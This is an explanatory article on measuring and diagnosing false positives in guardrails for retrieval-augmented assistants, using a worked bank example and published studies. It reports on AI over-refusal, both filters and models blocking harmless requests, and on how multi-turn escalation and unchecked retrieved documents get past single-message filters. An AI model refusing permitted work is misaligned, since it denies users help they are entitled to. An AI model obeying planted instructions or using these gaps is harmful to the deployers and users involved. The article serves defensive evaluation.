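# Guardrails in retrieval-augmented assistants: why false positives are slow to reduce, and why multi-turn escalation gets past single-message filters

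## What guardrails check in a retrieval assistant, and the two ways they err

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) assistant fetches documents from a store for each question and gives them to a large language model along with the question, so that the model can answer from a company's own text as well as from what it learned in training. Companies usually add guardrails, which are filters, separate from the answering model, that check messages, documents or answers and can block them. An input guardrail checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output guardrail checks the answer before the user sees it.

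Guardrails err by blocking harmless messages and by letting harmful ones through. For example, a hypothetical bank's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, in 20,000 conversations of five messages each. One message in 2,000 is malicious, or 50 a day. The input guardrail catches 90% of the malicious messages and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

### One question on its way through

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant what a transfer costs and learns that domestic transfers are free. The customer then types, "And if I send it abroad?"

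The application first combines the new message with the earlier ones, which the model needs to make sense of "it", and adds the bank's standing instructions, the system prompt. How much of this request reaches the input guardrail depends on the product and its settings. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud service, describes a default in which the guardrail evaluates every message in the request but not the system prompt. Once a builder marks any part as content to guard, most checks cover only the marked parts, and AWS suggests this as a way to check just the newest message. Llama Guard 4, a filter model that anyone can download, receives the conversation, but the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requests a verdict on the last message only. The commercial filter in Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* also screens the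 latest interaction, though some of its detectors use the earlier messages as context. Lakera's reasoning, which is sensible when one message contains the whole threat, is that previous calls have already screened the earlier messages and that a warning is most useful at a step where the application can still act on it.

So the guardrail may receive the full exchange about transfers, or only six words. It usually receives none of the bank's documents, because the search has not happened yet. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines an input guardrail as a classifier that receives only the query. The paper also reports tests of filters on prompts that already contained retrieved text, where harmless documents flipped about 11% of the input judgments.

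If the message passes, the application searches the store and retrieves text such as a page of the fee schedule. Documents can carry attacks too, in the form of instructions to the model hidden in a web page or an uploaded file. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building these filters, therefore has a retrieval stage, which according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* can filter or transform passages before they enter the prompt. With AWS's guardrail, a builder can easily leave retrieved text unchecked. The guardrail does not evaluate the results that an application's tools return to the model through the Converse interface. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* also explains that text marked only as a grounding source, meaning the reference against which the guardrail compares the answer, skips every other check, including the one for prompt attacks.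 If a bank marks its fee schedule this way, the guardrail checks answers against the schedule but does not check the schedule itself unless the builder adds a second mark.

The model now writes that a transfer abroad costs 1% of the amount. The output guardrail receives this answer and, in most designs, the question. Meta requires both for Llama Guard because the question supplies context. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) instead puts a scoring model called Jev around a small language model and gives the output check only the answer. An output guardrail receives the documents only where a particular check needs them. If the application streams the answer word by word, the customer may already have read it when the verdict arrives, and AWS warns of this for its relevance check.

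When a guardrail blocks something, the customer gets a sentence that the bank wrote in advance. AWS's system then logs "guardrail_intervened". It logs the same value when the filter only masked a name or an email address and let the rest of the answer through, so an analyst who counts those entries as blocks will count too many.

### What the checks look for

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* notes that input and output checks are the most common guardrails. Much of what they look for is harmful content, which Llama Guard 4 sorts into 14 categories. One category, non-violent crimes, includes fraud and money laundering. Another covers specialised financial advice, which is awkward for an assistant that is meant to discuss loans, though builders can rewrite the category descriptions.

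Checks for prompt injection look for text meant to make the model ignore its instructions. Microsoft's documentation for its Prompt Shields product separates attacks that the user types from attacks that a third party plants in a document. An assistant that retrieves only the bank's own fee pages is less exposed to planted text than one that reads customers' uploads.

Most off-topic requests are harmless. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that the ride-hailing company Uber runs around its assistants, and leaves each assistant's owner to decide whether to reject such requests. That decision determines what counts as an error, so blocking a request for a recipe is a false positive only if the bank allows such requests. In the paper's test, a list of forbidden requests caught only 14.5% of off-topic items, because nobody can list everything that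 lies outside an assistant's job. A list of permitted requests, after one round of refinement, caught 93.5%.

Personal-data checks look for things like account numbers and addresses, and often mask them instead of blocking the whole message.

The check most specific to retrieval tests whether the documents support the answer. It needs the source text, the question and the answer, so it can run only on output. AWS gives an example from banking in which the source gives 23.99% as the charge for late payment of a credit card bill. A customer asks about the card's transaction charge, and the model replies that it is 23.99%. The answer addresses the question, but the source gives that figure for a different charge, so AWS classes the answer as relevant but ungrounded, an error that a filter for harmful content would not catch.

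### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest guardrail is a rule, such as a list of banned words or a pattern that flags sixteen digits in a row as a possible card number. Rules are fast and take little compute, but they don't account for context. A small classifier learns from labelled examples. A language model can also act as a judge, reading a written policy together with the message and deciding whether the message complies. Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter model of this last kind, trained specifically for the task. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", plus the codes of any policy categories the message violates.

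Pal and colleagues at Uber compared four ways to build the filter. Matching each message to stored examples by similarity of meaning was fastest but did poorly on requests unlike those examples. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the assistants in its training data but worse on others. A hybrid of example matching and a language model was accurate but required maintaining two systems. They chose a language model alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reads the policy and produces a single token, allow or block. Because the customer waits while the filter runs, they wanted 90% of calls to finish within 0.1 seconds, which ruled out many larger models.

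Uber put ordinary customers first by choosing a model that approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set. The smallest candidate approved only 49% to 67%. The chosen model let through 15% of a general set of attacks, while the mid-sized Qwen3-8B let through 7% but blocked 7% to 15% of legitimate requests.

Many companies stack several checks. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a test in which engineers added content, jailbreak and topic checks one at a time to a simple retrieval chatbot. With no guardrails, the model and its system prompt caught 75% of policy violations. Adding the checks raised that share to 98.9% and the average response time from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. This is a vendor's test of its own product on 215 interactions, and it gives no separate rate for harmless messages blocked.

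### Scores, thresholds and the count of errors

Many guardrails produce a score and block when it is above a threshold. Scoring and deciding are separate steps, and AWS's *Concepts* describes a service that returns only scores and leaves the decision to the application. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, Jev gave the question "What is suicide?" a harmfulness score of 0.59. The filter blocks that question with a threshold of 0.5 but would let it pass with a threshold of 0.6. In grounding checks, however, a high score means good support, so a threshold of 0.7 blocks every answer that scores lower.

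For one day at the bank, the input guardrail's decisions come out like this:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious messages** | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| **Harmless messages** | about 1,000 (false positives) | about 98,950 (true negatives) | 99,950 |

"Positive" here means that the guardrail blocked. A false positive is a harmless message that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Three rates follow from the table:

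- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guardrail catches: 45 / 50 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it blocks: 1,000 / 99,950, or about 1%. The unit is messages. The share of conversations that suffer a block is a different number.
- Precision is the share of blocked messages that were in fact harmful: 45 / 1,045, or about 4.3%.

That last figure means that the filter blocks about 22 harmless messages for every malicious one it stops. Even a filter that scores very well in a published test can do this. Pal and colleagues report a precision of 96.3% for their best configuration, with a recall of 95.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.6%, but about half the items in their test should be blocked. In the bank's traffic, only one message in 2,000 should be. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the filter would stop about 48 malicious messages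 and some 3,600 harmless ones there, and its precision would drop to about 1.3% because malicious messages are so much rarer.

A high false-positive rate also doesn't reliably bring higher recall. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the guardrails of three cloud platforms at their strictest settings for *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*. One platform's input filter blocked 0.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts and caught 91% of 123 malicious ones. Another blocked 13.1% of the harmless prompts and caught 92% of the malicious ones. The tests ended before 10 March 2025, so they are weak evidence about the same products today, but the wide gap in false positives shows how much depends on the filter itself.

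### A block is not a refusal

When a customer gets no answer, the refusal may have come from the language model rather than a guardrail. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model will do so even without a filter. Unit 42 calls this alignment, and it can hide a guardrail's effect. When the researchers switched off the input filters, the output filters caught between zero and two of the 123 malicious prompts. In many cases the model had already refused, so the output filter had nothing to block.

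Cognetti and Krishnamachari distinguished filter blocks from model refusals by recording one of four outcomes for every prompt: blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. Without a filter, their small model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts and failed to answer 3 of 250 harmless ones. With Jev at the input and a threshold of 0.5, the share of harmful prompts answered fell to 2.4%, but 27 harmless prompts (10.8%) went unanswered. The filter accounted for 24 of these and the model for three, although one of the three was a counting error, because a keyword search mistook a good answer for a refusal. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a collection that tests for exaggerated caution, so ordinary bank customers would see a rate far below 10.8%.

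Many studies count only guardrail blocks or only model refusals. A study by She and colleagues, for instance, judged guardrail verdicts and did not count model refusals. Whether the filter or the model refuses also matters to the user. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters and models together on risky medical questions. It found that input filters made replies worse in one respect, because they blocked questions before the model could write a refusal that fitted them, and the user got a standard refusal instead. The bank's 1,000 are the filter's blocks alone, so changing the filter's threshold will not help customers whom the model itself turns away.

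### Two problems

Raising the threshold would reduce the 1,000 false blocks, but it would also let more harmful messages through, because harmless and harmful messages overlap in score. Jev gave 0.88 to a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo and 0.78 to a question that XSTest labels unsafe, so any threshold high enough to allow the judo question also allows the unsafe one. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% in production, but at the bank's volume, a rate just under 1% would still block hundreds of customers a day. To get down to 100, the bank needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% without losing many of the 45 catches, which takes a long time to achieve.

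The other concerns attackers who are not included in the count of 50. A single-turn filter judges one message, or one message and its answer, without the earlier conversation. In multi-turn escalation, an attacker moves from harmless messages towards a forbidden goal in small steps, so each message can score below the threshold while the conversation as a whole breaks the bank's policy. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) write in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that most safety mechanisms in deployed assistants, including retrieval systems, still evaluate each exchange in isolation. Pal and colleagues state that their results do not establish protection against multi-turn attacks. A recall of 90% does not measure this risk, because it covers only messages that somebody could recognise as malicious one at a time. If an attacker at the bank spreads a request over five innocent-looking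 messages and succeeds, the day's table lists all five as true negatives.

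## Measuring how often harmless messages are blocked

The 1% false-positive rate in the bank example is an assumption. A real bank's log would record only that the guardrail blocked 1,045 messages in a day, and somebody would have to find out how many of them were harmless. Pal and colleagues warn that a block rate is not a false-positive rate. The rate at which an old and a new version of a filter disagree is not one either. To calculate an error rate from either figure, somebody must first establish which decisions were right.

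### Writing the definition

The first step is to write down what "harmless" means, because people who work from a category name alone draw the line in different places. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) at Cisco had one language model label 392 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, under six definitions per category. The definitions ranged from a sentence or two in a published taxonomy to a long document with exclusions and worked examples. The resulting labels differed on 3 to 20 requests per 1,000 for hate speech and on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime, which includes fraud.

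A bank needs rules for labeling the borderline questions its own customers ask. A customer who asks how criminals clone cards may have seen a strange charge on a statement, or may be planning fraud. The document should specify how to label that question when nothing else in the conversation suggests fraud.

The measurement should also specify what labellers are judging. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels for prompts with two people's labels for 1,050 whole exchanges. The prompt labels matched one person's labels 61% of the time and the other's 57%, mostly because prompts labelled malicious had received safe answers. So false-positive rates should be based on message labels for input guardrails and answer labels for output guardrails.

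The false-block rate also depends heavily on whether "blocked" is defined to include prompts rejected for their length. Uber's service rejects 2.1% of production prompts for exceeding a length limit, before they reach the guardrail model. That is more than double the false-block rate of under 1% that Pal and colleagues report.

### Sampling the traffic

A measured rate of blocked harmless messages holds only for the kind of traffic it was measured on. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for attacks in a language model's internal signals. They set each threshold to block 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, a detector called MTK then blocked between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. When they reset the threshold using real users' prompts, the rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the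 average share of attacks caught on Llama-2 also fell, from 96.5% to 57%.

Test sets designed to be difficult also distort the rate. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 73.3% and a recall of 68.8% on 29 cases, some of them written to slip past the filter's own pattern list, and cautions that the figures describe how the filter fails, not how often. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of filters for prompt injection, one trained detector blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of harmless prompts that touched on security or on how models behave. If 1 in 100 of a bank's harmless messages were of the second kind, the detector's overall false positive rate would be about 1.5%. Calculating that rate from the benchmark requires knowing the bank's mix of messages.

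The sample should therefore be drawn at random from the bank's own traffic over at least a full week, preferably one that includes a payday. Repeated messages should stay in. If 200 customers a day send the same harmless sentence and the filter always blocks it, that is 200 false blocks a day. Pal and colleagues remove near-duplicates and limit how much any one source contributes, but they do this for test sets used to compare policy versions, where a single busy user could otherwise dominate the result.

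### Labelling and checking agreement

Ideally, two people label each message independently, without knowing what the filter decided. They should also receive some messages that passed, because labellers who see only blocked messages can guess the decision. At Uber, a stronger language model first predicts whether the policy permits the interaction, using the policy and the interaction but not the guardrail's verdict. Cases where the prediction and the verdict differ then go to independent adjudication, along with a sample of those where they match. NVIDIA recommends running such a judge several times on the same data and always adding manual labels where its answers vary between runs.

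The next check is whether the labellers agree, and here the raw percentage misleads. About 96% of the bank's blocked messages are harmless. Two labellers who each marked 96% of them "harmless" at random, without reading a word, would agree 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots on mental-health counselling, compared a language model's verdicts with those of a human expert. The two agreed on 86.8% of items, but kappa was only 0.327, because most items were harmful and chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

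How well people agree on safety labels depends heavily on the messages. In *PIDS-Bench*, two people agreed on whether a prompt was benign for 199 of 200 prompts, with a kappa of 0.85. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used borderline prompts that a strong filter had misclassified, and kappa was 0.55. The bank's blocked messages are probably closer to these borderline prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that language models disagree too, with pairs of models giving conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the items in one safety dataset.

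Labellers seem to agree more when they discuss the definitions first. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three labellers discussed the categories, added explanations and picked examples before they labelled 1,000 responses separately. They reached 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for groups. But people stop following a rulebook if it is long enough. Berlin and Swanda gave human annotators and three language models the same detailed document. Three people were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 non-violent-crime items, compared with 84 for the models. In one group of about 100 requests about pirating films and similar material, three of four annotators didn't flag the request, although the document listed piracy. Models can agree because they make the same mistake, so a bank that uses them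 still needs people to check a sample.

Labelling errors distort some figures more than others. Suppose the bank's labellers wrongly mark 5% of the 1,000 harmless blocked messages as harmful. The measured false-positive rate falls only from 1% to 0.95%, but measured precision more than doubles, from 4.3% to 9.1%, because the 50 mislabelled messages are counted as attacks along with the 45 real ones.

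### Computing the rate and its uncertainty

People need to label only the blocked messages to compute the false-positive rate. Malicious messages make up 0.05% of the bank's traffic, so the total message count can be used in place of the number of harmless messages.

The bank therefore needs few labels to measure the rate. If it labels 400 of the day's 1,045 blocked messages and finds 383 harmless, then 95.75% of the blocks are false, give or take 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That puts the day's false blocks between about 980 and 1,020, and the rate between 0.98% and 1.02%. If the bank had spread its 400 labels over all traffic, it would have found around four false blocks, and the interval for the rate would run from 0.3% to 2.5%.

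These intervals assume that messages are independent, but messages in the same conversation are not, since a customer whose question is blocked often asks it again. Treating each conversation as the unit gives a wider, more realistic interval. Days also differ, so an interval from a single day is weak evidence about next month.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran three filters on 1,805 harmless prompts and counted 33, 1 and 3 false blocks. The first filter clearly blocks more harmless prompts than the others, but the counts for the other two are too small to rank them. One false block is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.31%, and three are compatible with a rate from 0.03% to 0.49%.

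The false-block rate can be above zero even if a test finds no false blocks. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false blocks in n harmless messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p of about 3/n. So if none of 3,000 harmless messages are blocked, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. At the bank, that would still allow up to 100 false blocks a day.

### Breaking the rate down by topic and language

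A filter's average block rate can be low even when it often blocks harmless messages from one group of customers. *PIDS-Bench* tested filters on 250 harmless texts from each of four fields. A simple word-count classifier blocked none of the medical texts, 0.4% of the computer code and 1.2% of the financial texts, but 25.2% of the legal ones. A small neural model blocked an average of 25.4% of the legal texts, though its rate varied widely between training runs.

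Even "legal" may be too broad a category for measuring false positives. *Poly-Guard* (2025) divided one set of legal test items into 12 risk categories, and Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had false-positive rates from 0% to 23.3% across them, averaging 11.3%. Rates also differ between filters within the same field. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and a filter called ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%, while both caught more than 98% of the harmful ones.

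A false-positive rate is only informative alongside the recall at the same threshold. At least three filters in the *Poly-Guard* comparison had a false-positive rate of exactly zero in all 12 categories, which could be an excellent result or could mean that they hardly ever block anything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two classifiers that, in one test condition, blocked none of 300 inputs, harmful or harmless. A third filter blocked 99 of 100 harmful inputs, but its block rate on difficult harmless inputs was only about 20 percentage points lower.

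There is little published evidence on how the rate of false blocks varies by language. *PIDS-Bench*, for instance, covers only English, so a bank whose customers write in several languages has to measure this itself. A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate in one language. Suppose 5% of the bank's harmless messages are in Polish, and the filter blocks 4% of those and 0.84% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 1%, even though harmless messages in Polish are blocked nearly five times as often as the others.

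To find such gaps, the bank should label a fixed number of blocked messages for each language and topic, say 100, because a random sample would contain few from the smaller groups. Even if 20 topics have the same true rate, on average one will look unusual at the 95% level by chance, so the bank should check a second sample from any surprising topic before changing the filter.

### Why most blocks are false alarms

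The bank's precision of 4.3% follows from how rare attacks are. With b as the share of messages that are malicious, r as recall and f as the false-positive rate:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For the bank, that is 0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.009995). The table varies the inputs for 100,000 messages.

| Malicious share | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False blocks | Precision |
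|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 1% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 2,000 (the bank) | 90% | 1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100% | 1% | 50 | about 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 45 | about 100 | 31.0% |

The filter's precision falls from 98.9% on the even mix in the first row to 4.3% on the bank's traffic. Perfect recall would barely improve that figure, while cutting false positives by 90% would raise it sevenfold. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits their performance.

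Because nobody knows the exact share of attacks, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of shares. It also notes that the acceptable level of precision depends on how disruptive an intervention is. A bank can tolerate many false alarms if each one means a quick call before a large transfer, but far fewer if each one ends a routine conversation.

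Even a low false positive rate can make a detector impractical. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold while blocking 3% of harmless inputs, and suggests that providers would be unlikely to want to deploy it at those rates. At the bank, PromptGuard would catch about 11 attacks and block 3,000 harmless messages a day.

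### Stacked checks

When an assistant runs several checks, a harmless message has to pass all of them. If four checks each block 1% of harmless messages and err independently, 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, of harmless messages get through. Together the checks block the other 3.9%, or about 3,900 harmless messages a day at the bank. To keep the total at 1%, each check could block only about 0.25%.

Real checks often block the same harmless messages, so their errors may not be independent. If four checks each block 1% of harmless messages, the total is 1% when they all block the same ones and 4% when they never overlap. Results from Pal and colleagues give some idea of the overlap in practice, although they combined two lists in one model's instructions rather than running two filters in a row. The list of permitted requests alone led to false blocks on 3.6% of harmless items, and the list of forbidden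 requests alone on 8.7%. Together they led to false blocks on 8.2%, compared with the 12% expected if the errors were independent. The combined rate is still more than double that of the permitted list alone, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Finding the rate for a particular stack requires measuring the whole stack and logging every check that would have blocked a message, not just the first.

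### How many messages a comparison needs

Once the bank has a rate, it will want to know whether a change has improved it. The obvious method is a split test, in which half the users get the old version and half the new one. For the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of harmless messages needed in each arm is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

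With p₁ = 0.5% and p₂ = 0.4%, n is about 70,000 messages per arm. The bank collects the total of 140,000 in a day and a half, but an internal assistant with 2,000 messages a day, 1,000 per arm, needs 70 days. Detecting a larger drop, from 1% to 0.5%, takes only about 4,700 messages per arm, or five days for the same assistant. False positives are slow to reduce partly because improvements take longer to confirm as they get smaller.

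Running both versions on the same messages shortens the wait. In a split test, most of the noise comes from which messages happen to land in which arm. If both versions see every message, only the messages they treat differently affect the comparison. Suppose that out of 10,000 harmless messages, the old version blocks 50. The new version lets 12 of those through but blocks 2 that used to pass, so it blocks 40. The rates are again 0.5% and 0.4%, but the versions disagree on just 14 messages. About 11,000 messages are now enough, which the internal assistant collects in five or six days, and people need to label only the disagreements.

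The second version can run in shadow mode, which means its decisions are not enforced. Because those decisions never affect customers, the bank still needs a split test to find out whether people who would have been blocked stay longer or ask more.

### Missed attacks are much harder to count

False positives are easy to find because they are all among the blocked messages. At the bank, labeling 105 blocked messages turns up about 100 false positives. The five attacks that the filter misses each day are among the 98,955 messages that passed. Finding 100 missed attacks by random sampling would take about 2 million labels, or nearly 17,000 hours at 30 seconds a label.

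Even that effort might not produce a usable number. If labellers wrongly marked one harmless message in 1,000 as an attack, they would report about 2,000 false attacks along with the 100 real ones.

The usual solution is to sample more heavily where attacks are more likely. Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that their production system had flagged and 1,000 that it considered clean, then weighted each group by its true share of traffic. The bank could rank passed messages by filter score. If the top 2% contained four of the five attacks missed each day, finding 100 missed attacks would take about 50,000 labels. But if a sample of 1,000 from the other 97,000 messages happened to contain one attack, it would represent 97 a day and dominate the estimate.

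The bank can instead send known attacks through its own filter and count how many it catches. The labels are then certain, but a small number of attacks gives a wide confidence interval. Catching 45 of 50 is compatible with a true recall from 78% to 97%. The result also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought to include. In most reports, the false-positive rate comes from real traffic and the recall from a constructed test, so the two figures aren't equally trustworthy.

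### What the logs leave out

Complaints are a poor substitute for labels because a customer who gets a standard refusal may rephrase, phone the bank or give up without reporting the block. If one in 50 complained, the bank would hear about 20 of its 1,000 false blocks. A drop to 10 complaints could just as easily come from moving the complaint button as from fewer false blocks. Rephrased questions and abandoned conversations are better clues, though attackers rephrase too.

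Direct evidence on how many people a chat filter drives away is hard to find. The closest comes from Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, who work on account moderation at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A new model reduced wrongful account freezes by about 70%. In a randomised test, the share of users active each week was higher with the new model by a high-single-digit to low-double-digit percentage. The company withheld exact figures and confidence intervals, and a frozen account is far worse than one blocked question, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a chatbot. The test does suggest that wrongly blocked users can become less active, and that a company can measure this by wrongly blocking fewer of them.

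Blocking a message also stops the model from writing an answer, so the bank can't see whether that answer would have been useful, wrong or harmful. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with loans. A lender can test a stricter rule by checking whether the loans it would now refuse were repaid, but it has no repayment records for the people a looser rule would newly approve. Reducing false positives means loosening a filter, so the bank lacks the same kind of evidence. If it goes from 1,045 blocks a day to 145, it has no observed outcomes for the 900 messages it newly lets through.

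Standard statistical adjustments for a skewed sample may not fill the gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that they often fail in this setting, even when the data contain everything that influenced the decisions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses the same problem in patients whose treatment hid how they would have recovered without it, and uses experts' judgements for the uncertain cases. The bank has an advantage over both studies because it still has the blocked message. It can run that message through the assistant privately and have people judge the answer, but it won't learn how the customer would have replied.

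Fraud teams have tried two other methods. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about payments at Stripe, Manapat proposed randomly letting through a small share of the transactions the model would have blocked, to see how they turned out. If the bank let through one blocked message in 100, it would see about ten outcomes a day, each representing 100 blocked messages, and would admit an extra attack roughly every two days. That may be tolerable for off-topic questions but not for attempts to access another customer's account.

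The other method is statistical estimation. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) uses it to estimate how much fraud a payment filter's blocked transactions contained, as an alternative to labelling by hand, which takes staff and gives noisy results, and to waiting for chargebacks, the refunds that follow disputed payments. A chat assistant has no equivalent of a chargeback, so the bank would have less data to base such an estimate on.

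Privacy rules limit all of this work, because somebody has to read what customers wrote. Pal and colleagues keep raw prompts out of Uber's routine metrics. For debugging, the company retains only a sample, which it minimises or redacts, restricts to certain staff and deletes after a set period. If a bank with similar rules masked a sixteen-digit number in its log, a labeller couldn't tell whether the personal-data check had blocked a card number or a harmless reference number. If the bank deleted messages after 30 days, it couldn't relabel last quarter's sample when the definition of "harmless" changed. *HE-Guardrail* deals with the extreme case, a service that processes encrypted messages. The operator can't read the questions or the answers, so it can't fall back on human review.

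## Finding out why harmless messages are blocked

The labelled sample shows that about 1,000 of the bank's daily blocks are false, but it doesn't show what caused them, and different causes need different repairs. If the filter reacts to the word "kill" in a question about cancelling a payment, the filter needs changing. If a check rejects a correct answer because the search didn't fetch the right page, the search needs changing and the check can stay as it is.

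### Sorting the blocks

An analyst should first confirm that a guardrail blocked the message, since the answering model may have refused by itself. Such refusals can vary widely between models. When *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%.

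If a guardrail did block the message, the log should show which check fired and, where the filter reports one, which policy category it applied. Many blocks under "specialised financial advice", for example, would point to the policy and not the filter. The analyst can then run the blocked item again with one thing changed:

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the alarming word with a neutral one | The message passes | Wording |
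| Ask an easier question on the same subject | The easier question passes | Specialist subject matter |
| Remove the retrieved text from what the filter receives | The verdict changes | Retrieved text |
| Compare the blocked answer with the retrieved passages | The passages support it | A misfiring support check |
| Compare the blocked answer with the whole document store | Only a page that the search missed supports it | The search |
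| Send each retrieved passage to the injection check alone | One passage sets it off | Instructions in an ordinary document |

If the filter is a language model, each test needs a few repeats.

Nobody can do this for 1,000 messages a day, so it helps to group them by topic first. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic used it to group conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, and looked at the groups that seemed least worrying. Some of these conversations were requests for help with résumés, and others concerned the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. An analyst might have guessed that the Dungeons & Dragons conversations would be flagged, but probably not the résumé requests.

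### Alarming words in harmless requests

Researchers have built several collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, which Cognetti and Krishnamachari used to test their filter, has 250 of them. The hard portion of OR-Bench, another test of excessive caution, has 1,319. *Poly-Guard* describes its method as placing potentially harmful keywords in safe contexts, and notes that such collections stay small because people have to write and label the prompts by hand.

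NotInject applies the idea to prompt-injection detectors, using harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced the collection, found that some detectors had learned to rely on such words as a shortcut. One of them, ProtectAIv2, gave "ignore" so much weight that it classified a harmless sentence as an attack.

Filters can block more harmless messages when the messages contain more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) split NotInject into three groups of 113 prompts, with one, two or three trigger words per prompt. A filter called Granite blocked two of the prompts with one trigger word (1.77%) and 12 of those with three (10.62%). WildGuard blocked one and three prompts in the same two groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Two other filters blocked none of the prompts.

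Wording alone can cause false positives, even in a detector that uses no machine learning. *PIDS-Bench* includes a detector that matches fixed patterns, such as phrases for overriding instructions. It caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test, yet it flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts about security and model behaviour.

Raising the threshold does little to reduce errors of this kind, because the detectors usually give them high scores. In one training run of a neural detector in *PIDS-Bench*, 32.1% of these harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher and 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower. Only about 5% fell in between, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could release at most that many. The researchers also tried every threshold for three detectors of their own. No threshold kept the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the security-related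 prompts they had taken from public collections. The lowest average block rate any of the detectors reached was 22.6%.

Two general safety filters blocked fewer of the security-related prompts, 15.2% and 18.0%, but caught fewer than half of the injection attacks. The researchers suspect that detectors learn features that attacks share with legitimate security text, though they didn't test this directly.

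### Specialist subject matter

A filter can also block a question that contains no alarming words because the question is technical. Anthropic trained filters from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and one version was meant to stop information about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the filters blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally did better.

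The written rules listed explaining high-school chemistry as an example of harmless content, so the harder questions may have been less like what the filters had learned to allow. On ordinary traffic to Claude, the improved filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. A bank's filters might block accountants, or small-business owners asking what counts as a suspicious transaction, more often than customers overall.

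Legal questions produced an even wider range. One part of *Poly-Guard* takes its rules from the Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, and tests whether filters can tell requests that break those rules from requests that don't. Across 19 filters, the false-positive rate ran from 0% to 87.5%. Seven filters had a rate of zero, but five of those caught nothing at all:

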